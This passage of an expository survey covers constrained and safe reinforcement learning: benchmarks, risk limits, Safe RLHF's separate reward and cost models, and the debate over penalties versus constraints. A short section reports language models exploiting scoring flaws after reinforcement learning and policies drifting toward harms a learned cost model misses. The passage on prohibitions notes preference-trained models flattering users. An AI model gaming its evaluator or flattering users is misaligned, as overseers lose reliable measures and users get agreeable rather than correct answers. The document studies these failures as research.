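The researchers compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per task. On the four navigation tasks, CSPO earned the highest reward of the methods that kept to the limit. In PointGoal, where a robot must reach targets and avoid hazards, CSPO scored 23.8, the ordinary multiplier scored 21.8, and the PID multiplier scored only 6.4 at a cost just over the limit. Results on the locomotion tasks were less consistent. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with a speed limit, CSPO scored about 2,008. The PID multiplier scored 2,798 and another method, FOCOPS, scored 2,871, both within the cost limit. The researchers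 set α to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. The results support the correction for navigation, but they do not show that CSPO is the best method in general.

### Reward and safety in a larger benchmark

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on their benchmark of eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The tasks include pushing a block past hazards, crouching under a low ceiling, and walking without putting certain legs on the ground. They trained each method ten times per task for 500 million steps and counted the final policy as safe if its average cost was below 25. All the methods in the table except FOCOPS and CRPO have PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, in their names or build directly on it.

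| Method | Treatment of cost | Highest safe reward (of 24 task levels) | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts a multiplier with a PID controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent how much cost it has left | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the limit is broken | 8 | 71% |
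| FOCOPS | Bounds the cost of each update | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 58% |

The ordinary multiplier was safe on 23 of the 24 levels but seldom earned the most reward. P3O earned the most on eight levels but broke the limit on seven others. A designer who can check a policy before using it might prefer P3O and discard the failures, but one who has to trust the method on a new task has reason to choose the ordinary multiplier.

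Safety did not always require giving up much reward. In one recorded episode of the simplest navigation task, the agent trained with PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while the agent trained with CRPO went round most of the hazards and reached 31.

The rankings partly reflect settings unrelated to safety. On the block-pushing task, changing one PPO setting, which limits how far the policy can move in one update, raised the rewards of three methods from 25–34 to about 81. They then outscored FOCOPS, which had previously been ahead. Tomilin and colleagues also measured how many training runs a fair comparison needs. The margin of error was about 40 percent of the average score with three runs and 22 percent with five. CSPO's lead of about 9 percent over the ordinary multiplier on PointGoal came from five runs, so it is weak evidence by this standard.

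All of these robots received exact readings of their own position and nearby hazards. When the researchers gave them camera images instead, no method, even one that ignored costs, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the constrained methods earned less and kept to the limit less reliably.

### Keeping within the limit while learning

Training may cause a great deal of harm even if the final policy is safe. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that most algorithms for CMDPs, including CPO, are safe only after they converge. Their paper instead requires the expected cost to stay within d in every episode, including the first.

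Their agent keeps a set of models of its environment, all consistent with the data it has gathered. It follows a policy only if the predicted cost is within the limit under every model. As it gathers more data, the models' predictions converge, and it can use policies it previously had to rule out. With enough sampled models, at least one is close to the real environment with high probability, so a policy that is safe under all of them is probably safe in reality. A formal guarantee can require a large number of models, though the researchers report that far fewer are enough in practice.

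The agent also needs to start with at least one policy that is safe under every model it considers possible. The delivery robot would have to know about the slow route before its first run. Vignola and colleagues point out that without prior knowledge of this kind, nobody can certify any policy as safe.

An agent can also learn from recorded runs instead of by trial and error. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a type of model that learns to predict the next action from the reward and cost still to come in a recorded run. A user can then request high reward and low cost, but if few recorded runs combined the two, the result may be far from the request. The model also learns to match the requested cost, whereas a CMDP only requires the cost to stay below a limit. Bai and colleagues add a cost penalty whose multiplier adjusts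 during training, and use one trained policy for several limits.

### Limits on the probability and severity of bad runs

A limit on the average is a poor fit when a single bad run does the damage. A designer can instead limit the probability that a run's total cost C exceeds d:

P(C > d) ≤ ε

With ε at 0.02, at most one run in fifty may exceed the limit. A stricter alternative requires the average cost of the worst 2 percent of runs to be at most d. In finance, the first is called a limit on value-at-risk and the second a limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

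Tangri and Calliess use an even stricter condition based on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean μ and variance σ². Besides keeping μ within the limit, the policy must satisfy

(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)²

At ε = 0.02, the factor on the left is 49, so the average cost has to lie at least seven standard deviations below the limit. Applied to the robot's two routes, the four kinds of limit give these results:

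| Requirement, with d = 1 | Largest share of fast runs | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost within the limit | 25% | 7.00 |
| At most 2% of runs above the limit | 2% | 6.08 |
| Average of the worst 2% within the limit | 0.5% | 6.02 |
| Cantelli's condition | 0.13% | 6.01 |

A limit on the probability of a bad run does not depend on how bad the run is. If the fast route cost 400 instead of 4, the probability limit would still allow the robot to take it once in fifty runs. The limit on the average would allow it once in 400 runs, and the limit on the worst 2 percent once in 20,000. For rare but very severe harm, the probability limit can therefore be weaker than the ordinary CMDP's limit on the average.

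Cantelli's condition is very strict, but it can be worth using because a program can estimate it from few runs. If 2 percent of runs exceed the limit, a batch of 100 contains about two of them, and the estimated rate is typically wrong by about 70 percent of its value. The mean and variance depend on every run in the batch, so their estimates vary less from batch to batch, provided that most runs have some cost.

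Tangri and Calliess tested their method, Canary, on three simulated tasks: a four-legged robot with a limited battery, a robot that avoids hazards on its way to a target, and a small frozen lake with icy patches. They trained each method 30 times per task and counted a training run as safe if at most 2 percent of episodes in its second half exceeded the limit. The table shows CPO with a limit on probability instead of its usual limit on the average.

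| Task | Canary | CPO with a CVaR limit | CPO with a probability limit | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery: safe | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Battery: reward | 81 | 123 | 203 | 1,321 |
| Hazards: safe | 87% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Hazards: reward | 4.0 | 6.4 | 12.1 | 69.0 |
| Frozen lake: safe | 87% | 53% | 7% | 0% |
| Frozen lake: reward | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Canary was at least as reliable as the others on every task, but its robots did little. On the battery task, it earned about 6 percent of the reward that unconstrained PPO earned. Some of the failures in the table were near misses. On the battery task, CPO with a probability limit exceeded the limit in 3 percent of episodes, against a target of 2 percent, and scored zero for safety.

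The experiments also show why strict conditions can be worthwhile despite their drawbacks, because assuming that costs follow a bell curve can make robots seem much safer than they are. With Canary, the average cost on the battery and hazard tasks settled five to six standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a bell curve, the violation rate would be about one in a billion on the battery task and one in ten million on the hazard task. The actual rates were roughly two million and thirty thousand times higher, respectively.

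### Separate labels for help and harm

Language models are now an important application of CMDPs. Ordinary RLHF learns a single reward from people's comparisons, so one number has to reflect both how useful an answer is and how much harm it could do. In 2023 Dai and colleagues proposed Safe RLHF, in which people judge separately which of two answers is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model r, and the harmfulness comparisons train a cost model c.

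The language model then learns to maximise the average of r while keeping the average of c within a limit. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, PPO updates the language model on

r − λ(c − d)

while the multiplier λ adjusts during training. A further term keeps the language model close to the one it started from.

Suppose a user asks a risky question. A full answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, and a polite refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. With λ at 0.5, the full answer is worth 3.5 and the refusal 2, leaving out the constant. With λ at 1, they are worth 2 and 3. The refusal is worth more once λ exceeds 0.8. If the average cost over all questions is above the limit, λ rises and the model refuses more of the risky ones.

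The refusal has a negative cost because people also label each answer as safe or unsafe, and the cost model learns to give safe answers costs below zero and unsafe answers costs above it. Zero is therefore the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. In the setting of *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the cost can go as far below zero as above it, so LeCun's premise that a cost has a lower bound at zero does not hold here. Simply minimising such a cost would keep pushing the model towards answers that look even safer, whereas a limit on expected cost removes that pressure once the model is within the limit.

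Negative costs loosen a limit on average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9, so a model can meet a limit of zero while one answer in ten is seriously harmful. The designer would prefer every answer's cost to stay below zero, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* notes that this is hard to achieve with neural networks, so Dai and colleagues and many others limit the average instead.

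### After Safe RLHF

Several later methods change the kind of limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) requires the model to be safe with high confidence, and RAD (2026) limits the whole distribution of costs instead of only its average. Safe RLHF needs a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model, so other methods try to reduce the resources needed for training. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer.

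*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the adjustable multiplier but gives it a maximum, so that it does not grow for ever when no policy can meet the limit. The paper applies this method to Pythia-70m, a very small language model, using reward and cost models released by the Safe RLHF project. If the maximum is too low, however, the multiplier cannot enforce the limit. With a maximum of 0.8, the delivery robot would always take the fast route, because that route would still be worth 6.8, compared with 6 for the slow one.

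In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) compared Safe RLHF with ordinary PPO and with their own method, PbCRL, which trains the cost model differently. They started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the answers. Safe RLHF had a win rate of 79.4 percent for helpfulness and 76.5 percent for harmlessness, compared with 72.5 and 60.7 percent for PPO and 80.7 and 82.1 percent for PbCRL.

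A gain in harmlessness is expected from a limit on harm, but the gain in helpfulness is odd, because a limit can only remove policies from consideration and so cannot raise the highest reward available. Yet Safe RLHF also had a higher average reward-model score than PPO, 4.05 against 2.78. If PPO was trained on that reward alone, it must have stopped well short of the best policy, and some of Safe RLHF's advantage may come from better-tuned training. Li and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

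### How a learned cost can mislead

The limit in Safe RLHF applies to the cost model's estimate of harm, which can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains how training makes such errors worse. A learned reward may be accurate on average over the answers that people compared, but training moves the policy towards answers with high scores, including those that the reward model overrates. Training with a learned cost similarly favours harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

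Suppose that 1,000 answers to a question all have a true cost of 3, and that the cost model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will typically be about −0.2, so that answer passes as safe. If it is also helpful, training will make it more likely, even without any intent to deceive on the language model's part.

Most of the direct evidence of this effect concerns rewards. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that, on a tool-use benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the scoring in 0.6 percent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. The difference suggests that training against a score can encourage exploitation, but the survey calls the evidence only suggestive, and it comes from one family of models on one test.

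Li and colleagues applied Safe RLHF's method of learning a cost to simulated robots, where they could compare the learned cost with the true one. The algorithm learned only from comparisons between runs and safe-or-unsafe labels, not from the true costs. The table gives the true average cost of the final policies on three navigation tasks. RLSF is an earlier method that learns from human feedback whether each part of a run is safe.

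| Task and limit | Trained on the true cost | Safe RLHF's cost learning | RLSF | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 8.2 | 18.5 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 20.1 | 34.9 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 4.3 | 37.5 |

Li and colleagues report that every policy had settled within the limit according to its own cost model, but with Safe RLHF's cost learning the true cost exceeded the limit by 20 to 35 percent. RLSF erred in the opposite direction, producing robots that were very safe but achieved little. Their return on Button was −2.0, compared with 9.0 for the robots trained on the true cost.

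The researchers attribute the underestimates to the cost model learning from comparisons, which show that one run is worse than another but not by how much. True costs often have a long tail, because a robot that hits one obstacle is likely to hit others soon after. If nine runs cost 15 each and a tenth costs 105, the average is 24, above a limit of 20. A cost model might give the nine safe runs −1 each and the unsafe run 4. These scores rank the runs correctly and classify each one correctly as safe or unsafe, but their average is −0.5, so the policy appears to meet the limit.

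This fault differs from gaming, because the average would be wrong even if the robot never searched for the cost model's mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that a learned limit can fail, but not that the policy exploited it.

### Inferring the limit from preferences

PbCRL corrects the underestimate by training the cost model to give unsafe runs higher costs. Safe RLHF's training pushes the estimated cost of an unsafe run above zero, while PbCRL's pushes it above a higher number, δ, which stretches the upper end of the cost distribution. If the unsafe run in the example had an estimated cost of 12 instead of 4, the average would be 0.3 and the policy would correctly fail the test.

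On Goal and Push, a δ of 1 brought the learned costs closest to the true ones, 0.1 made little difference, and 2 made the robots too cautious. PbCRL therefore adjusts δ during training to bring the share of runs that the cost model classifies as unsafe closer to the share that people label unsafe.

A simpler remedy is to keep Safe RLHF's cost model and set a lower limit. This reduced the true cost on Goal, but it gave a worse balance between reward and safety than PbCRL. Choosing the lower limit also requires the designer to know how far off the cost model is, which is impossible if the true limit exists only in people's judgements.

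PbCRL also collects new labels as the policy changes. When the researchers trained the cost model only on data gathered beforehand, the robots' true cost was 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, above the limits of 20 and 35. With new labels on a small number of the robots' own runs, the true cost fell to 18.5 and 34.9. This is expected if a policy drifts towards behaviour that a fixed cost model misjudges, whether or not the policy exploits particular errors.

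New labels help only as long as people can recognise harm, and Li and colleagues assume that the labels contain no mistakes. In their language-model experiment, Safe RLHF and PbCRL had almost the same average learned cost, at −2.97 and −3.03, but their harmlessness win rates from the outside judge differed by 5.6 percentage points. If that difference is more than noise, the cost model missed some aspect of harm that the judge detected.

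## Whether a single reward can replace a constraint

In a constrained MDP, the designer gives the agent a reward, a cost and a limit on the cost. Training would be simpler with a single reward that already took account of the cost. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which he stated in 2004, is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical reward. If this hypothesis is right, a designer could always replace any such limit with a well-chosen reward.

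### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They describe a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history records everything the agent observes and does. Because agents seldom control exactly what happens, the ranking also has to cover lotteries, which give each of several histories a probability. Some reward reproduces the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

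- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the designer either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
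- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step but not on the histories.

All but the last come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that the designer can give each history a utility and rank lotteries by expected utility. The reward at each step could then be the change in utility, but calculating it might require the whole history. Temporal γ-indifference removes that need. If u is utility, t is a step and h is the history that follows it,

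u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The reward r(t) depends only on the agent's latest observation and action. Researchers call this a Markov reward.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards cannot capture every task. This holds whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs. In one example, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must then keep moving in it. A Markov reward here depends only on the current cell and move, so it is the same whether or not the move matches the previous one.

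A smaller example of the same kind shows why no choice of numbers helps. Suppose a robot passes through two corridors and must keep to opposite sides in them, either left then right or right then left. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second. If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible total V, then

L₁ + R₂ = V and R₁ + L₂ = V

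so the four rewards add up to 2V. The two unacceptable policies earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, which therefore also add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so each must equal V, and the robot has no reason to avoid them. The designer can solve the problem by including the robot's choice in the first corridor as part of the state. Bowling and colleagues trace this kind of failure to temporal γ-indifference, because the value of keeping left in the second corridor depends on what came before.

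Other tasks that a reward cannot express matter less in practice. If a designer requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches, no reward can rank a policy that takes that action above one that does not, but the two policies behave identically.

Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. People do not choose tasks at random, so these results do not show how often a real designer would meet the problem. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no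 single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who does not know where the agent will operate may be unable to write one.

Goals that involve risk can also require memory. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 to add to it. Suppose the agent's score is its average total minus k times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it received gives a total of exactly 1 every time, which scores higher if k is above 2. The agent can do this only if the state includes the number it received. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express tasks that involve risk, several objectives, or what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example of the last kind is always keeping a way back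 to the depot open.

### Why a cost limit does not fit

Adding information to the state does not always help with a limit on expected cost, because such a limit also violates independence and continuity. For example, suppose the delivery robot chooses between the fast route (reward 10, cost 4) and the slow one (reward 6, no cost), with a limit of 1 on expected cost. The designer ranks every lottery within the limit above every lottery that exceeds it, and prefers more reward among those within it.

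The designer therefore prefers the slow route to the fast one. Suppose instead that the robot chooses between them only a quarter of the time and otherwise takes the slow route. Choosing the fast route then gives an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 1, which is within the limit, while choosing the slow route still gives an expected reward of 6. The designer now prefers the fast route, so the ranking violates independence.

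Call this mixture of routes M. The designer ranks M first, the slow route second and the fast route last, so continuity requires some mixture of M and the fast route to be exactly as good as the slow route. No such mixture exists, because M already uses up the whole limit. Adding any chance of the fast route, however small, breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than the slow route. Bowling and colleagues use a different example to make the same two points about constrained MDPs.

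So no reward can reproduce the designer's whole ranking. But the designer may only need the agent to end up with the right policy. Designers usually try to achieve this by subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward.

### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong choice when a requirement is not negotiable. They write about deep learning in general, where the objective is usually a loss to minimise. Their central example is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so as to

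minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε

where ε is between 0 and 1. As x rises, the cosine falls and the sine grows, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows, which is arcsin ε. With ε at 0.5, this is π/6, where the cosine is about 0.87.

With a penalty coefficient c instead of the limit, the problem is to minimise

cos x + c sin x

This function equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, and it rises to a hump in between. Its lowest point is therefore always at one end of the interval:

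| Coefficient | Best x | sin x | cos x |
|---|---|---|---|
| c below 1 | π/2 | 1 | 0 |
| c equal to 1 | 0 or π/2 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 |
| c above 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Limit of 0.5 instead of a penalty | π/6 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

A penalty coefficient c below 1 fails to enforce the limit, and one above 1 reduces performance far more than the limit requires. The Lagrange multiplier for this limit is about 0.58. Setting c to that value makes the slope of the penalised function zero at π/6, the correct solution, but the function is being minimised and π/6 is its maximum on the interval.

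Ramirez and colleagues found the correct solution for each limit they tested by adjusting the multiplier during training. They needed a controller with enough damping, because the plain multiplier method does not converge on this problem.

Their criticism does not apply to a penalty on only the excess above the limit. In the example, this penalty would be c × max(0, sin x − 0.5), and any c above about 1.73 makes π/6 the best choice. This works because the formula contains the limit. It is harder when the limit is on an agent's expected cost, because the excess depends on the average over all runs and a reward for a single step cannot measure it.

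### What it takes to find a coefficient

Even where a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take several training runs. Ramirez and colleagues replicated an experiment in which a neural network had to work with at least half of its parameters set to zero. They started with one coefficient that left 25 percent of the parameters in use and another that left 85 percent, and repeatedly halved the range between them. The search took seven full training runs to come within one percentage point of the target. They report that a constrained method can do this in one run.

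In another experiment, a classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70 percent. The researchers tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 percent, and the six largest raised it to 75 percent or more. The researchers then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adjustable multiplier, and the classifier reached the target with 15 of them. It was 84 percent accurate with the adjustable multiplier and 74 percent with the coefficient that came closest to the target. Adjusting the multiplier lengthened training by about 5 percent in this task and less than 2 percent in the other.

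The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might find a coefficient that works, probably between 1 and 2.15. The comparison therefore shows that a step size is easier to choose than a coefficient, but it does not show that the penalty would fail on this task. Both experiments used supervised learning. The multiplier is harder to adjust in reinforcement learning, where the policy changes and estimates of cost are noisy.

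Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit makes a developer easier to hold accountable than a penalty does. Suppose a developer requires a language model to give no unsafe answers, but trains it with a penalty for unsafe ones. Lowering the penalty coefficient may make the model more helpful but also lead it to give a few unsafe answers, and the developer's coworkers can mistake this for routine tuning. If the developer states a limit, anyone can check whether the model meets it, and relaxing it is a visible change. A developer who uses a penalty can still measure and publish the rate of unsafe answers, but there is no stated limit to compare it with.

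They accept that penalties suit preferences with no clear threshold, and that a model may meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data.

### Requirements that only a changing reward can meet

The cosine example allows only one fixed x. If the limit applied to an average and the agent could randomise, it could choose 0 half the time and π/2 the other half. The average sine and average cosine would both be 0.5, which is better than the 0.87 of the best fixed choice. With a coefficient of 1, the agent could then choose the best policy, but it could equally choose any other mixture of 0 and π/2. Constrained MDPs have this difficulty because their policies can randomise. For the delivery robot, a penalty coefficient of 1 makes both routes worth 6, so taking the fast route a quarter of the time is no better than always taking it.

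*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three regions. An agent in the central region must move to one of two outer regions at the next step. From an outer region, it may stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. An agent that chooses between its available moves by a coin toss solves the task, spending a third of its time in each region.

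Suppose the designer rewards each step in the centre with 1 and each step in the two outer regions with λ₁ and λ₂ respectively. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent returns to the centre whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the outer regions. If either is above 1, the agent stays forever in the region with the larger reward. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward. No choice of λ₁ and λ₂ makes the right policy earn more than every other policy.

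Constrained MDPs have strong duality, meaning that with the right multipliers the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. However, several policies can tie for that value in the penalised problem, and the agent cannot tell from the value alone which of them meets the requirements.

The researchers' repair is to add the multipliers to the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of λ₁ and λ₂, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. After training, it keeps adjusting the multipliers as it works. For the first outer region, the rule is

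λ₁ ← max(0, λ₁ + η(1/3 − share of the last period spent there))

where η is a step size. The multiplier serves as a memory of how far the agent has fallen behind. When it has neglected a region for long enough, that region's multiplier passes 1 and the agent goes there and stays. It never settles on the coin-tossing policy, but its time adds up correctly.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and that the main objective comes within a margin of its best possible value that shrinks with η. They assume that

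- some policy meets every requirement with room to spare,
- the rewards are bounded, and
- each period gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's average rewards.

They also tested the method on a square area with four regions, in which the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time, respectively. The agent met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

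The delivery robot's cycle of three slow runs and one fast run was a problem only because training might stop at the wrong point. When the multiplier is part of the state, the cycle continues after training, and the robot takes the fast route exactly a quarter of the time. It also switches routes immediately, because it has already learned what to do at each value of the multiplier. In the three-region task, an agent that had to relearn its policy after each change took about 8,000 more training runs to switch.

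This approach requires the agent to measure its costs after deployment. A robot can count its collisions, but a language model may get no feedback on whether its answer harmed someone. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average cost. The agent always maximises a single reward, but that reward changes according to how well the agent has met the cost limits, so the limits remain part of the design.

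### When a large enough penalty is sufficient

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that a fixed penalty can ensure safety when the requirement is to avoid certain states altogether. The paper studies deterministic systems with bounded, discounted rewards, in which an agent that enters a failure state can never leave. The agent starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever.

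Under these assumptions, any large enough finite penalty for failure provably makes every optimal policy safe, and no other safe policy performs better.

The reason is easiest to see when an agent that leaves the safe set always fails within n steps. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, leaving can gain the agent at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. The penalty p is worth at least γⁿp at the moment of leaving, so the agent stays if

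p > 1/(γⁿ(1 − γ))

Once the penalty is large enough, the agent never incurs it, so its return is the same as in the constrained problem and raising the penalty further changes nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and n at 10, a penalty of 111 is enough.

The required penalty can be very large if the agent discounts heavily and failure comes late. With γ at 0.9 and n at 100, the formula gives about 376,000. This could apply to a robot that drives too far to return to its depot on its remaining battery, but keeps running for another hundred steps. Massiani and colleagues note that designers often cannot calculate the smallest sufficient penalty.

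*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) allows actions to have uncertain outcomes. An agent may then be unable to rule out failure, so the paper defines a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of failure. It assumes that rewards are not discounted and that every run eventually ends in a safe or an unsafe state.

Their penalty depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest expected time, under any policy that is certain to finish, before a run ends. The controllability C is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. If rewards for ordinary steps lie between R_min and R_max, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be below

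(R_min − R_max) × D/C

and also no higher than R_min. The agent's optimal policy is then safe whatever the task rewards are.

Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, runs last at most 20 steps on average, and a riskier policy always adds at least 0.1 to the probability of failure. Taking the risk can then save the agent at most 20. With a penalty of 200, the added risk raises the expected cost by at least 0.1 × 200 = 20, so any larger penalty makes the riskier policy worse overall. This calculation must exclude pairs of equally safe policies. The definition of C literally requires including them, but then C would be zero and the formula would give no finite penalty.

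### The experiments and the cost in learning speed

Calculating D and C exactly would require the designer to examine every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training. Their algorithm uses the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has predicted so far as the penalty. It treats C as 1, which is often wrong when actions have uncertain outcomes, so the theorem does not guarantee the results of the experiments.

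The researchers compared penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced at random. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The penalty the agent estimated for itself gave a good balance between safety and learning speed.

They then used a harder version of a simulated navigation task in which touching any hazard ended the run. Their method failed much less often than an ordinary adjustable multiplier, CPO, or an algorithm that used the environment's default penalty of 1, but it also earned less reward. The constrained methods still learned short, risky routes even with their cost limit set to zero, the best value the researchers found. The comparison favours the large penalty for tasks where any contact is a failure, but it did not include a task that allows some cost.

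Massiani and colleagues explain that large penalties can slow learning because the agent may explore too little and the calculations may become numerically unstable. A network that must predict both a loss of 200 and a difference of 1 between two safe routes may take a long time to learn the difference accurately. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although any larger one is equally good in theory.

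### Why both sides can be right

Critics of penalties consider limits that allow some cost, while the proofs that support penalties concern states that the agent should never enter. In the delivery robot example, a penalty coefficient above 1 makes the robot always take the slow route. This is right if the limit on expected cost is 0, but too cautious if the limit is 1, because the robot earns 6 when it could earn 7 within the limit. Similarly, in the cosine example, every coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, which would be the right answer if the limit on sin x were 0.

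A penalty can replace a constraint more easily when the cost limit is zero, because the optimal policy then incurs no cost and an overly large penalty does not make it worse. With a positive limit, the agent should incur cost up to the limit and then stop, but a fixed penalty per unit of cost gives it no reason to stop there.

In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) connect the two cases by adding the cost incurred so far to the state and penalising only the runs whose total cost exceeds the limit. They prove that a large enough finite penalty keeps the expected cost within the limit, and that an infinite one keeps every run within it. The policy may still earn less reward than the limit allows. Every fast run by the delivery robot exceeds the limit of 1, so a penalty large enough to satisfy the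 limit makes the robot give up the fast route entirely.

The penalty needed also depends on the environment. Suppose a designer calculates a penalty of 200 for a building where every riskier policy raises the probability of failure by at least 0.1, then moves the robot to a building where some shortcuts raise it by only 0.01. The added risk now lowers the robot's expected return by only 2, so the robot takes any such shortcut that saves more than two steps. A designer who relies on a penalty therefore has to know the environment well enough to show that the penalty is sufficient.

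### Strict priorities

A designer might instead want safety to come first in every environment, with reward used only to choose between equally safe policies. Researchers call such an objective lexicographic because it ranks policies the way a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

A strict priority satisfies independence but violates continuity. Suppose the designer ranks a safe delivery first, staying safely in the depot second, and an accident last. If safety has strict priority, staying in the depot is better than attempting a delivery with any chance of an accident. Continuity requires some probability of an accident at which the two options are equally good, and there is none, so no finite penalty can express the priority for all lotteries. Bowling and colleagues cite 1953 work by Melvin Hausner, who dropped continuity and obtained utilities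 with several dimensions instead of one.

Strict priority can make a robot useless when its actions have uncertain outcomes. If every delivery carries a one-in-a-billion risk of an accident and staying in the depot carries no risk, the robot never leaves the depot, whatever the delivery is worth. The large penalty in *ROSARL* has the same effect within a given environment, because it makes the agent accept any loss of reward for the smallest available gain in safety. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are very risk-averse, and suggest smaller penalties for less serious failures.

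The designer could let the robot treat all policies with an accident risk below one in a million as equally safe. The robot would then deliver, but this threshold is a limit on the probability of an accident, and the robot would again have a reason to use up all the risk it allows.

### Whether prohibitions are easier to specify

Penalties, limits and strict priorities all require the designer to say what counts as harm. Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that this is easier than saying what people want. Which of two answers is better depends on who is asking and on many qualities that affect each other, such as detail, tone and accuracy. Cheng says that prohibitions are separate and finite, and that a person can check each one independently. Each added prohibition removes some answers and restores none, so after enough of them, any remaining answer should be roughly acceptable.

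Cheng uses this difference to explain why models trained on people's preferences often flatter their users. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is correct, so a reward model can learn to give agreement higher scores. Cheng also cites studies in which training only on bad answers worked about as well as standard methods. In one, penalising wrong reasoning without rewarding correct reasoning matched PPO on mathematics problems.

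The mathematics result shows that a model can learn well from its mistakes, but it is weak evidence that prohibitions are easier to specify. Penalising wrong answers ranks policies in the same way as rewarding right ones, and either way the designer has to specify a grader that can recognise a right answer.

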